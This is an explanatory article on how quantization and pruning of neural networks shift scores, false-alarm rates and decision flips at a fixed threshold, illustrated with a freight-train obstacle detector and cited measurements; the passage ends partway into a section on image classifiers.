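# How model compression changes detection thresholds and false-alarm rates in safety-critical classifiers

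## What do compression and a detection threshold do in a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Many safety-critical classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Such a network turns each input into a number, and the surrounding system raises an alarm when that number reaches a preset threshold. Model compression makes a trained network smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it. Its two main forms are quantization, which stores or computes the network's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes parts of the network. Both change the network's output, so the same threshold can give different error rates after compression.

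The reference model is the uncompressed network on which the engineers set the threshold and gathered their safety evidence. The compressed model is the pruned or quantized version that goes into service. A flip is an input on which the two models lead to different decisions.

As an example, we use a freight train with a camera at the front. Once a second, a neural network, which we call the camera network, receives an image of the track ahead. Its output determines whether the train brakes for an obstacle.

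### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

For each image the camera network computes a score between 0 and 1, higher the more the image resembles the training images that contained obstacles. The train's control system compares the score with a threshold, say 0.80, and raises the alarm at or above it. The distance between score and threshold is the margin: an image with a score of 0.83 has a margin of 0.03. (Where a classifier picks among many classes, the margin is the top class's score minus the runner-up's.)

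Images of clear track are benign inputs and images with an obstacle are hazardous ones. Two kinds of input and two possible decisions make four outcomes. Suppose the engineers run the camera network on 101,000 labelled test images and count:

| | Alarm (score 0.80 or more) | No alarm (score below 0.80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the track | 950 detections | 50 misses | 1,000 |
| Clear track | 100 false alarms | 99,900 correct passes | 100,000 |

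The false-positive rate is the share of benign images that set off the alarm, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate is the share of hazardous images that set it off, here 95%, and the miss rate is the remaining 5%. The operating point is the pair of false-positive and detection rates at the threshold in use. Many authors write "sensitivity" or "true-positive rate" for the detection rate, and "specificity" for one minus the false-positive rate. Accuracy is the share of all images classified correctly, 99.85% in the table. It is a poor guide here because a network that never raised an alarm would still reach 99.0% on the same images.

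Every threshold has its own operating point. At a threshold of 0.60, the camera network might catch 980 of the 1,000 obstacles and flag 600 clear images, while at 0.90 it might catch 900 and flag 20. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for all possible thresholds. Google's teaching page *Classification* traces the name to Second World War radar.

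The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random hazardous image gets a higher score than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. If every score from the camera network were halved, the AUROC would not change, because the images would stay in the same order, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.80 would never sound. The AUROC also covers many false-positive rates that are too high to be useful to a railway, since rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the curve's width.

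### Why false positives have to be so rare

A miss is more frightening than a false alarm. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), which covers a detector for freight trains, takes as its top-level hazard a signal of "no obstacle" when there is one. Even so, engineers cannot simply set the threshold very low and let the train brake at every doubt, for two arithmetic reasons.

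The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per hour of operation, so it depends on how often the detector runs. The camera network makes 3,600 decisions an hour, nearly all of them about clear track, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 3.6 false alarms per hour. If each one stopped the train, a ten-hour run would include 36 emergency stops. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) notes that needless emergency braking jams the line, and cites a suggestion from the KOMPAS project to accept at most one such braking in 10,000 hours. If every flagged image stopped the train, meeting that limit would require a false-positive rate of about one in 36 million. Designers can ease this requirement by having the system wait for several suspicious images in a row before it acts. The limit also depends on what the alarm does. The same paper allows many more false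 positives for a warning horn than for a brake, because the horn doesn't hold up traffic.

Low false-positive rates can mean frequent false alarms in other vehicles too. For a system that warns drivers of hidden hazards, *Evidence of Absence* (2026) sets a limit on false positives and maximizes detection within it, which is known as the Neyman–Pearson approach. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% of time windows produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, so even the strictest limit meant roughly one a minute. The hazard-free recordings lasted only about six minutes, so one alarm more or less changes these hourly figures by almost ten.

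Suppose one image in 100,000 shows an obstacle. Over ten million images, the camera network at the operating point in the table catches 95 of the 100 obstacles and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which deals with intrusion detection in computer systems, credits Axelsson with the general result that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the event is rare enough. It cites one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks.

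*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) reports on a model that caught 93% of the dangerous situations in one set of building-site images. Its specificity was 11%, meaning that it also flagged 89% of the safe scenes. The paper predicts that such a monitor would cause alarm fatigue and that operators would switch the warnings off.

### Why engineers compress networks

Training usually leaves a network's weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cover an enormous range of values and take four bytes each. ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, has 11.69 million weights, which take up about 47 megabytes. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) describes small embedded processors with a few hundred kilobytes of memory and a power budget in milliwatts. A train can carry a bigger computer, but the alarm still has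 to come early enough for the train to brake. Using 8-bit integers instead cuts the memory to a quarter and the energy for each multiply-and-add to about a twentieth.

Engineers often have to quantize a model because their chip cannot run it otherwise. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026) compares accelerator chips for neural networks and lists 8-bit integers as the only number format for two of them, the Hailo-8 and the Axelera Metis. The Hailo-8 typically draws 2.5 watts, while the graphics card used as the baseline is rated at 230 watts. The Texas Instruments accelerator described in the company's guide *Quantization* also runs only quantized models, though it accepts 8-, 4- or 2-bit integers. The reference model cannot run on such hardware, so the engineers' evidence about it concerns a network that never goes into service.

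### One weight, quantized

Quantization replaces each real number with the nearest point on a grid and stores the number of that grid point, which is an integer. Grids with uneven spacing exist, but even spacing suits the hardware. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the standard formula in two steps:

q = clip(round(x / s) + z, low, high)

x̂ = s × (q − z)

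Here x is the original number, q is the stored integer, and x̂ is the value the network then uses. The scale s is the width of one grid step, and the zero point z is an integer that shifts the grid. The limits low and high are the smallest and largest integers in use, for example 0 and 255 with 8 bits. Rounding picks the nearest integer, and clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with that limit.

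Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.30. For weights, engineers commonly set z to 0 and drop the lowest integer so that the grid is symmetric around zero, as in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020). With b bits, the scale for this layer is then 1/(2^(b−1) − 1). At 8 bits the scale is 1/127. Dividing 0.30 by the scale gives 38.1, which rounds to 38 and converts back to 38/127, or 0.2992. At 4 bits the integers run from −7 to 7 and the scale is 1/7, so the same division gives 2.1, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 2/7, or 0.2857. The error is 0.0143 at 4 bits, about eighteen times the error of 0.0008 at 8 bits.

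Quantizing a model to 8 bits can produce different weights depending on the convention used. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) also describes a "full range" variant that keeps the lowest integer and, for a layer like this one, uses a scale of 2/255 at 8 bits. With this variant, the same weight becomes 0.2980 at 8 bits and 0.2667 at 4.

Nagel and colleagues describe a trade-off between rounding error and clipping error. Rounding error is at most half a step, which on the first grid above is 0.0039 at 8 bits and 0.071 at 4 bits. Clipping error has no upper limit. A weight of 1.30 on that grid becomes 1, for example. Widening the range avoids clipping but makes every step wider, which can increase rounding error. If a single weight of 10 widened the range to ±10, the weight of 0.30 would become 0.3150 even at 8 bits.

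The zero point is useful for activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next while the network processes an image, because their range is often not centered on zero. If they run from −0.50 to 2.05, an 8-bit grid with a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 50 covers that range exactly and represents zero without error as the integer 50. An exact zero matters because networks produce many zeros when they pad the edges of images and replace negative activations with zero. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for hardware developers, lets the zero point of activations vary but fixes that of the weights at 0, because a shifted grid for the weights would require an extra sum for every input.

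A single error of 0.0008 is negligible, but the camera network computes its score through millions of multiplications, and Abushahla and colleagues note that errors from one layer carry through the layers after it.

### Kinds of quantization

Post-training quantization converts the finished reference model without retraining and needs at most a small sample of inputs. According to *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026), it takes minutes, while retraining takes days. In its basic form, it rounds each weight in the reference model to produce the corresponding weight in the compressed model.

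Quantization-aware training includes rounding in the training process. In each forward pass, the software rounds weights and activations to the grid and converts them straight back, so the training loss includes the rounding error. The underlying weights stay in 32 bits, and training adjusts them. Training works by following slopes, but the rounding function is a staircase, flat almost everywhere. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats the staircase as a sloping line within the clipping range. Engineers usually apply quantization-aware training to the reference model as a last stage of training. It tends to preserve accuracy better than direct conversion, but the extra training also changes the weights, so rounding is no longer the only difference from the reference model.

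Kiseleva's *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) distinguishes weight-only quantization, which leaves the activations in floating point, from weight-and-activation quantization, which rounds both. Weight-only quantization saves memory, but a chip that does only integer arithmetic needs weight-and-activation quantization. ONNX Runtime, a program that runs trained networks, offers weight-only quantization at 4 bits, according to its documentation, *Quantize ONNX Models*. The errors in the weights are the same for every image, whereas rounding the activations adds an error that varies with the image.

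Weights are fixed after training, so software can compute their range directly, but activations vary from image to image. In static quantization, engineers run a sample of images, called the range-setting data, through the network beforehand and use the recorded activations to set fixed ranges. They may use the smallest and largest values recorded, or cut the range at a percentile so that one outlier does not widen it. Dynamic quantization computes new ranges for each input, which is usually more accurate but always takes more computation. ONNX Runtime recommends static ranges for convolutional networks, a common design for images, and dynamic ranges for transformers, the design behind language models. With static ranges, any activation beyond the limit is clipped, however important it is for classifying the image.

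### Two meanings of "calibration"

Most of this literature calls range-setting data "calibration data". In the study of classifiers, however, calibration means how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, as defined in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025). If the camera network is well calibrated in this sense, about 80% of the images with a score of 0.80 contain an obstacle. "Probability calibration" is a clearer name for this second meaning. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* uses "calibration" both ways in neighboring passages, first for the data that determine the scaling factors and then for the trustworthiness of the network's confidence. *Evidence of Absence* also uses it for the recordings used to choose the threshold.

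A network can have well-chosen activation ranges and still produce badly overconfident scores. A good operating point doesn't require calibrated probabilities either. A threshold of 0.80 works well if most images with obstacles reach it and few clear images do, regardless of what share of the images scoring exactly 0.80 contain obstacles.

### Pruning and retraining

Pruning methods differ in the size of what they remove. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, in the simplest case those already closest to zero. Pruning half of a row of four weights, 0.30, −0.02, 0.45 and 0.01, leaves 0.30, 0, 0.45 and 0. The grid of weights keeps its shape, and *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (2025) notes that any gain in speed typically depends on special hardware. For instance, one generation of NVIDIA chips can double its throughput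 when two of every four neighboring weights are zero.

Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, filters or layers, leaving a smaller network of ordinary form that runs faster on ordinary graphics processors. It usually reduces accuracy more than unstructured pruning does for the same share of weights removed. It can remove whole layers only from networks with a bypass that carries the signal around the gap, as Baltieri and Peruzzi explain. Quantization and pruning overlap somewhat, because every weight with a magnitude below 0.071 rounds to zero on the 4-bit grid above.

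Pruning damages accuracy because training had tuned the remaining weights to work alongside those now gone. Retraining, or fine-tuning, continues the training on what is left so that the remaining weights make up for the loss. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, compare two schedules. One-shot pruning removes everything in a single step and then retrains. Iterative pruning alternates: to remove 80% of the weights in eight equal steps, it takes out 10% of the original number each time and retrains after every step. (For very large models "one-shot" often means that there is no retraining at all. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) gives SparseGPT and Wanda as methods of that kind.)

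Janusz and colleagues favor retraining until a measure such as accuracy on separate validation images stops improving. By then the remaining weights have changed. Accuracy depends only on whether the answers are right, so a stopping rule based on it does not limit how far an individual score can drift from the reference model's score.

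## How does compression push scores across a fixed threshold?

Compression changes the camera network's scores but leaves the threshold at 0.80. An image of clear track that scored 0.79 in the reference model may score 0.81 in the compressed model, and the train then brakes unnecessarily. How often this happens depends on the size and direction of the score changes, and on how many images score close to the threshold.

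### From a rounded weight to the score

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, or kernels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel by nine neighboring inputs and adds up the products. Quantization puts each weight off by a fraction of a grid step, so the sum is off by

error = s × (e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + e₉x₉)

Here s is the grid step, e₁ to e₉ are the rounding errors measured in steps, and x₁ to x₉ are the inputs. *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (Urban, 2026) compares two kernels on a uniform image patch, where all nine inputs equal x. The first kernel has errors of +0.4, −0.4, +0.3 and −0.3, which cancel, so its output is exact. The second has nine errors of +0.1, which are individually smaller but add up to 0.9, so its output is off by 0.9 × s × x. Rounding to the nearest grid point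 minimizes each error separately, regardless of whether the errors cancel.

Neighboring pixels in real patches tend to be similar, so the sum of a kernel's rounding errors matters most. This sum produces an average error that is the same for every image, because the weight errors are fixed and the inputs to most layers have a positive average. The rest of the error varies with the patch's content and averages to zero.

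Urban measured both parts of the error in a small classifier with 20,280 weights that sorts photographs into ten categories. With 4-bit weights, the constant part was 7 to 11% of the standard deviation of a layer's output and made up about 40% of the squared error. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 60.4%. Each layer adds a learned constant, called a bias, to every sum. Changing the biases to cancel the average error brought accuracy back to 75.3%. With 8-bit weights, plain rounding did not lower accuracy.

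Some networks lose much more accuracy than others at 8 bits. Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, challenged a common assumption that rounding errors cancel within a layer. They studied MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier in which some layers compute each output channel from only nine weights, so the errors have little chance to cancel. Rounding to 8 bits with a single scale per layer cut its accuracy from 71.7% to 0.1%. Correcting the average errors alone raised it to 52.0%. Much of the remaining loss came from channels with very small weights, for which the single scale was too coarse. Evening out the channels' ranges before rounding raised accuracy to 70.9% without the correction and 71.2% with it. *Fighting Quantization Bias With Bias* (2019) calls the average error "mean activation shift" and lists Inception-V1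 and DenseNet, along with MobileNet, as designs that still degrade significantly at 8 bits.

In Urban's 4-bit network, each layer would produce a squared error of 1.4% to 4.3% of its squared output if its inputs were exact. With all five layers quantized, this error grew from 1.4% after the first layer to 45% after the last.

Random errors can also become a constant shift when a network replaces negative activations with zero. Suppose an activation should be 0 but has an error of +0.1 or −0.1, each half the time. After the replacement it is 0.1 or 0, so its average is 0.05 instead of 0.

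The camera network's last sum is the logit, which can be any number. The logistic function converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Because this function always rises and a score of 0.80 corresponds to a logit of 1.39, comparing the logit with 1.39 gives the same decisions as comparing the score with 0.80. Errors are easier to follow on the logit scale because the same change in the logit changes the score by different amounts, depending on the starting score. Raising the logit by 0.2 takes a score of 0.80 to 0.83 but a score of 0.990 only to 0.992.

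### Activations beyond the expected range

Suppose the compressed model uses static quantization and, as in the earlier example, represents one channel in steps of 0.01 from −0.50 to 2.05, the range of its activations in the range-setting data. In service, headlight glare on wet metal drives the channel to 3.00. The compressed model uses 2.05 instead, an error of 0.95, whereas rounding a value within the range causes an error of at most 0.005.

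Clipping at the upper limit can only lower an activation, so clipping errors do not cancel the way rounding errors can. If a channel responds to obstacles and raises the score, clipping it lowers the score and may cause a miss. Clipping may instead raise the score and cause a false alarm if the channel responds to something harmless, such as a signal post, and normally lowers the score.

In a 2019 paper, Nagel and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by limiting MobileNetV2's weights to the range from −15 to 15 without rounding them. Accuracy fell from 71.72% to 67.06%, and correcting each layer's average error restored it to 71.15%, so most of the loss came from a constant shift. Clipped activations are harder to correct because they cause errors only in images whose activations exceed the limit, and adding a constant to the bias would also change the scores of all the other images.

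The choice of range-setting data matters most for rare inputs. If one image in 100,000 shows an obstacle, a random sample of 200 images from normal service has a 0.2% chance of including one. The limits would then reflect only clear track, unless the engineers added obstacle images on purpose. However, a single outlier in the sample can widen the grid steps for every image.

### Pruned weights and outdated statistics

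Pruning also shifts averages. The earlier pruning example used a row of four weights, 0.30, −0.02, 0.45 and 0.01. If each input averages 1, the row's average output is 0.74. Removing the two smallest weights changes it only to 0.75, but removing the three smallest lowers it to 0.45. Removing three also reduces the spread of the output. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the output's variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which falls by 31%.

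When engineers remove a whole neuron, they can keep its average contribution. In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) multiply the neuron's average activation by its outgoing weights and add the result to the biases of the next layer. If the neuron averages 0.40 and feeds the next layer through a weight of 0.5, the bias there rises by 0.20. This constant cannot reproduce how the neuron's activation varies from input to input, so the method removes the neurons that vary least. In DeiT-Base, a transformer image classifier, removing 20% of the neurons in the targeted layers lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 80.9% without retraining. Removing 55% lowered it to 57.6%.

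Many convolutional networks use batch normalization, which subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. Both values are computed when the reference model is trained, and they no longer fit once pruning has changed the activations. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) shows that the stored standard deviation is then too large, so each layer passes on activations with too little spread, and the loss compounds from layer to layer. If each layer lost 10% of the variance, about 7% would remain after 25 layers. In ResNet-20, a small network, removing 90% of the weights put more than 99.4% of the test images in a single class. An alarm network in this state would give nearly every image the same score, so the train would brake almost always or almost never.

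The remedy is to run a sample of images through the pruned network and store the means and variances it produces, leaving the weights unchanged. Saikumar and Varghese did this with 6,400 images. The accuracy of an earlier MobileNet with 80% of its weights removed rose from 0.1% to 43.4%, compared with 72.0% before pruning. With 40% removed, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 71.6%.

Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, found that this remedy works less well under heavy pruning. After they removed 70% of the weights of ResNet-50, a larger network, re-estimating the statistics raised its accuracy on ten-category photographs from 10.9% to 88.6%, close to the original 93.3%. After they removed 90%, accuracy after re-estimation was only 28.0%. They attribute the difference to some channels losing nearly all their signal while others in the same layer keep much of theirs. Rescaling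 each channel separately before re-estimating, with little correction for the nearly dead ones, raised accuracy to 55.6%. On VGG-16, a network without bypasses around its layers, the same method reached 29.6%, compared with 38.9% for re-estimation alone.

These results are accuracies, and a network that has recovered most of its accuracy may still have a different false-positive rate at the old threshold. The new statistics, like activation ranges, also depend on the sample used to estimate them. Engineers usually merge batch normalization into the neighboring weights before they quantize, so they have to re-estimate the statistics before that merge.

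### Shift, spread and noise

All these errors end up in the logit. A simple equation separates their effects:

compressed logit = a + b × reference logit + noise

The number a shifts the logits by the same amount for every image. The number b stretches or shrinks the distances between logits. The noise is the remainder, which varies from image to image. Engineers can estimate all three by running both models on the same images and fitting a straight line to the logits. The scatter around the line is the noise.

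A common shift or a stretch by a positive b doesn't change the order of the images, so the AUROC stays the same. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a more general bound. The AUROC can change by no more than the probability that the score gap between a random hazardous input and a random benign one changes by at least its original size, and a common shift doesn't change any gaps.

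It does change the operating point. An upward shift adds false alarms and removes misses, and a downward shift does the reverse.

Noise usually raises both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. In the example test, 500 clear images scored between 0.60 and the threshold, and only 100 scored above it. Random errors in both directions will move more of the 500 above the threshold than of the 100 below it. Among the 1,000 obstacles, 950 scored above the threshold and only 50 below, so the same errors create more misses than they correct.

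Noise also widens the spread of the scores. *ScoreShield* (2026), which studies noise added deliberately to similarity scores to protect privacy, says that the noise smooths both score distributions. If the noise is independent of the scores, the variances add, so benign logits with a standard deviation of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.46 have a combined standard deviation of 1.10. In a histogram of benign logits, this looks the same as a 10% stretch, but the noise also changes how the images rank by score.

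*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) contrasts two kinds of damage in an artificial data set with 1,200 examples and 64 features. Translation moves all the scores by the same amount. Attenuation weakens the signal that separates the two classes but leaves unrelated variation unchanged.

| Change | AUROC | Accuracy at old threshold | Accuracy at new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 73.5% | 71.9% |
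| Large translation | 0.804 | 55.0% | 71.9% |
| Signal reduced to 0.6 of its strength | 0.759 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Signal reduced to 0.3 of its strength | 0.670 | 57.9% | 63.5% |

The translated classifier's accuracy was close to chance at its old threshold, although its AUROC was identical to the undamaged classifier's. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. The remaining 9% appears to result from fitting a threshold to a limited sample, since refitting the undamaged classifier's threshold lowered its accuracy to the same 71.9%. For the two attenuated classifiers, a new threshold recovered only 17% and 37% of what full retraining would have regained.

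Varshney constructed these changes by hand, so the results show which statistics can reveal each kind of damage, but not how often compression causes it. A separate measurement on a real language model with 1.5 billion weights suggests that some attenuation does occur. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced the model's activations to about 93% of their strength along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, while rounding to 8 bits caused no reduction. Varshney recommends fitting the straight line described above before choosing a remedy, because translation can occur while AUROC stays stable, and a drop in AUROC doesn't identify the cause.

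The same distinction applies when the surroundings change but the model does not. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) considers a LiDAR (laser ranging) object detector whose threshold engineers carry over from one set of driving conditions to another. If the values have only shifted, choosing a new threshold in the new conditions compensates. If correct and wrong detections have become harder to tell apart, any threshold that meets the same limit on wrong detections must discard more of the correct ones.

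### Small changes in the tail

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only the highest-scoring thousandth of clear images sets off the alarm. A small change to the whole score distribution can considerably change how many clear images score above the threshold.

Suppose the benign logits follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure them in units that give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold t has to be 2.326 to flag 1% of benign inputs, 3.090 to flag 0.1% and 3.719 to flag 0.01%. If compression adds m to the mean and multiplies the standard deviation by k, the new false-positive rate is

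Q((t − m) / k)

where Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above z. For the 1% target and a shift of 0.2, t − m is 2.126, and 1.7% of the distribution lies above that. A 10% wider spread also gives 1.7%, because 2.326 / 1.1 is 2.115. Both changes together give 2.7%. The table lists the factors by which the false-positive rate grows:

| Change in benign logits | Target 1% | Target 0.1% | Target 0.01% |
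|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Spread grows by 10% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Both | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

The same change in scores has a larger effect on the false-alarm rate when the target is stricter, because the bell curve falls more steeply, in relative terms, farther from its center. A small shift m multiplies the rate by roughly e^(m × t), where t is the threshold's distance from the center and both are measured in standard deviations. When the spread widens, the exponent grows with the square of t, so widening has a larger effect than a shift at strict targets.

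If the camera network's benign logits followed the bell curve, the shift alone would raise its false alarms from 3.6 to 6.9 an hour, and the shift and wider spread together would raise them to about 15 an hour.

Accuracy would barely reflect the change. Suppose the logits of obstacle images have the same spread and all logits rise by 0.2. On the 101,000 test images, false alarms increase from 100 to 193 and misses fall from 50 to 33, so accuracy goes from 99.85% to 99.78%. A fall of 0.2 is more dangerous because misses rise to 74, an increase of almost half. But false alarms drop to 50, so accuracy improves to 99.88%.

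Real tails may not follow the bell curve. The clear images with the highest scores may come from a few kinds of scene, such as a shadow across the rails or plastic sheeting in the wind, and compression may shift the scores of those scenes by more or less than the average. The tail may also have a different shape. The Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharper peak than the bell curve and a tail that thins out more slowly. With the same standard deviation and a 0.01% target, the three factors would be 1.3, 2.2 and 2.8 instead of 2.2, 3.6 and 6.9. But if many clear images scored just below the threshold, a small upward shift could raise the false-alarm rate by more than the bell curve predicts.

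The shape of a tail is hard to learn from ordinary test sets because they contain so few false alarms. At a rate of 0.01%, 100,000 clear images produce about ten. The factors above are therefore best read as a warning about sensitivity. Predicting the effect on a particular network requires scores from that network.

### Which decisions cannot change

An error in the score changes a decision only if the score was close enough to the threshold. Suppose compression changes no image's logit by more than η. Any image whose logit is farther than η from the threshold then keeps its decision. If η is 0.2, only images in the camera network with logits between 1.19 and 1.59, or scores between about 0.77 and 0.83, can get a different decision.

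For a classifier that picks the class with the highest score, the safe distance doubles. As Kiseleva explains, the top score can fall and the runner-up's can rise by at most η each, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 2η. A decision with a margin above 2η therefore cannot change. If the top two scores are 4.0 and 3.5, an η of 0.2 brings them to 3.8 and 3.7 at worst, and the decision stays the same. With an η of 0.3, they could become 3.7 and 3.8, and the decision could flip. The factor of two also applies to an alarm network that computes separate logits for "obstacle" and "clear track", since its score depends on the difference between them.

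Compression cannot flip a decision that meets the condition, and it may not flip most of the others either. In practice, η is hard to find because it has to cover every input that the system might receive. The largest score change in a test sample is only a lower bound on η, and a single clipped activation in service could cause a larger change.

Kiseleva also estimates how far the boundary between two decisions moves in input space. The estimate is the change in the gap between the two class scores, divided by the gap's slope, which is how quickly the gap changes with the input. If the gap changes by 0.1, the boundary moves by 0.2 where the slope is 0.5 and by 2 where the slope is 0.05. The same error in the scores can therefore reclassify a much wider range of images where the gap changes slowly with the input.

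The margin condition helps explain why accuracy often changes little under compression. In *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) reduced the weights of several image classifiers from 8 bits to 4 in stages. The least confident predictions changed first, and many of those were already wrong. A prediction that moves from one wrong class to another does not lower accuracy. In Urban's network, 8-bit rounding changed 1.4% of the predictions while accuracy stayed the same.

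That protection is weaker for an alarm. At a threshold of 0.80, compression is most likely to flip the decision on images that score near 0.80, even though the network is fairly confident about them. An alarm also has only two possible decisions, so every flip either corrects an error or creates one. Accuracy stays the same only when corrections and new errors are equal in number, and even then compression may have replaced some false alarms with misses.

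### Scores that come in steps

A final score stored as an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Google's specification for LiteRT, its software for running networks on small devices, fixes those values for the two usual final steps, the logistic function and softmax. (Softmax turns the logits of several classes into probabilities that add up to 1.) The scale is 1/256, the zero point is −128 and the stored integer runs from −128 to 127, so the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 255/256, or about 0.996.

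Such a system would never raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.999. The reference model could have worked well at that threshold, because its 32-bit scores can come much closer to 1. After conversion, the detection rate and the false-positive rate would both be zero, and anyone who monitored only false alarms might mistake this for an improvement.

Lower thresholds can also cause problems if they are close to 1. If the software rounds to the nearest step, every image with a probability above about 0.994 receives the same top score. No threshold can then separate an image at 0.9999 from one at 0.995, which a detector with a very strict limit on false positives may need to do. At a threshold of 0.80 the effect is slight, since the alarm would start at a reference score of 0.799 instead of 0.80.

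With LiteRT's format for log-softmax, the logarithm of the softmax probability, an alarm set at the same threshold can go off too readily instead of never. The format's steps are 1/16 wide and its highest value is 0, which stands for a probability of 1. The next value down is −0.0625, which stands for 0.939. The threshold of 0.999 is −0.001 as a logarithm. With rounding to the nearest step, any probability above about 0.97 becomes 0 and sets off the alarm.

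Other software may use different scales, so engineers have to check the output format of the program and chip in the train. They can often avoid the problem by comparing the logits from before the final step with a converted threshold. Those logits may also be 8-bit numbers, but if they range from −10 to 10, adjacent values are about 0.08 apart, which still allows a threshold at 6.91, the logit that corresponds to 0.999.

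Coarse scores also make error rates easy to miscalculate. On any finite test set, the false-positive rate jumps whenever the threshold passes a score that occurs in the data and stays constant in between. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines software that screens the actions of AI agents by text similarity. The public code estimated error rates at thresholds missing from its list by interpolating linearly between neighboring points. For one very simple classifier, this gave a false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5. Counting the benign inputs that reached the threshold gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

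## How many decisions change when accuracy stays the same?

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many inputs. Suppose compression pushes the scores of 20 false alarms and 20 detected obstacles below the camera network's threshold. On the 101,000 test images, false alarms drop from 100 to 80 and misses rise from 50 to 70. Accuracy stays at 99.85% because there are still 150 errors in total. But the miss rate rises from 5% to 7%, even though the decision changed on only 40 images, or 0.04% of the test set.

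The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the number of right answers that become wrong and the number of wrong answers that become right. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect it.

### Changes that cancel out

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They applied six quantization methods to chat models and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the 16-bit model's, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only the method that rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the activations in 16 caused hardly any flips. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would add another 20 to 40% on multiple-choice questions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*,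 credits Xu and colleagues (2021) with an earlier version of the measure, called "label loyalty".

Dutta and colleagues explain that gains and losses balance because the model favors its wrong answers by smaller margins, which makes them easier to change. Otherwise, losses would probably exceed gains, since a good model has more right answers than wrong ones and, with four options, a changed wrong answer has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the largest Llama 2 model's top answer led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right, but by only 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. Changed wrong answers also became right somewhat more often than one time in three, because the remaining options were not equally likely.

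An alarm with a strict threshold has no such tendency towards balance, since random errors usually add both false alarms and misses.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) sorts the flips of two language models that pick one option from a fixed list. The table shows its results for the larger model, Clef (27 billion weights), on 31,275 questions.

| Compressed version of Clef | Flips | Worse | Better | Wrong to wrong | Accuracy change (points) |
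|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −0.07 |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −0.11 |
| 4-bit integer (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 |
| 4-bit floating point (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −0.65 |

Judged by accuracy, Q4_K_M looks like the best of the four, although it changed almost four times as many decisions as Q8_0.

### Flips near the boundary in image classifiers

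Kiseleva's experiments cover image classifiers, which are closer to the camera network. They use four public datasets: a small set of handwritten digits, the larger digit set MNIST, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, and the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, sorted into ten categories.

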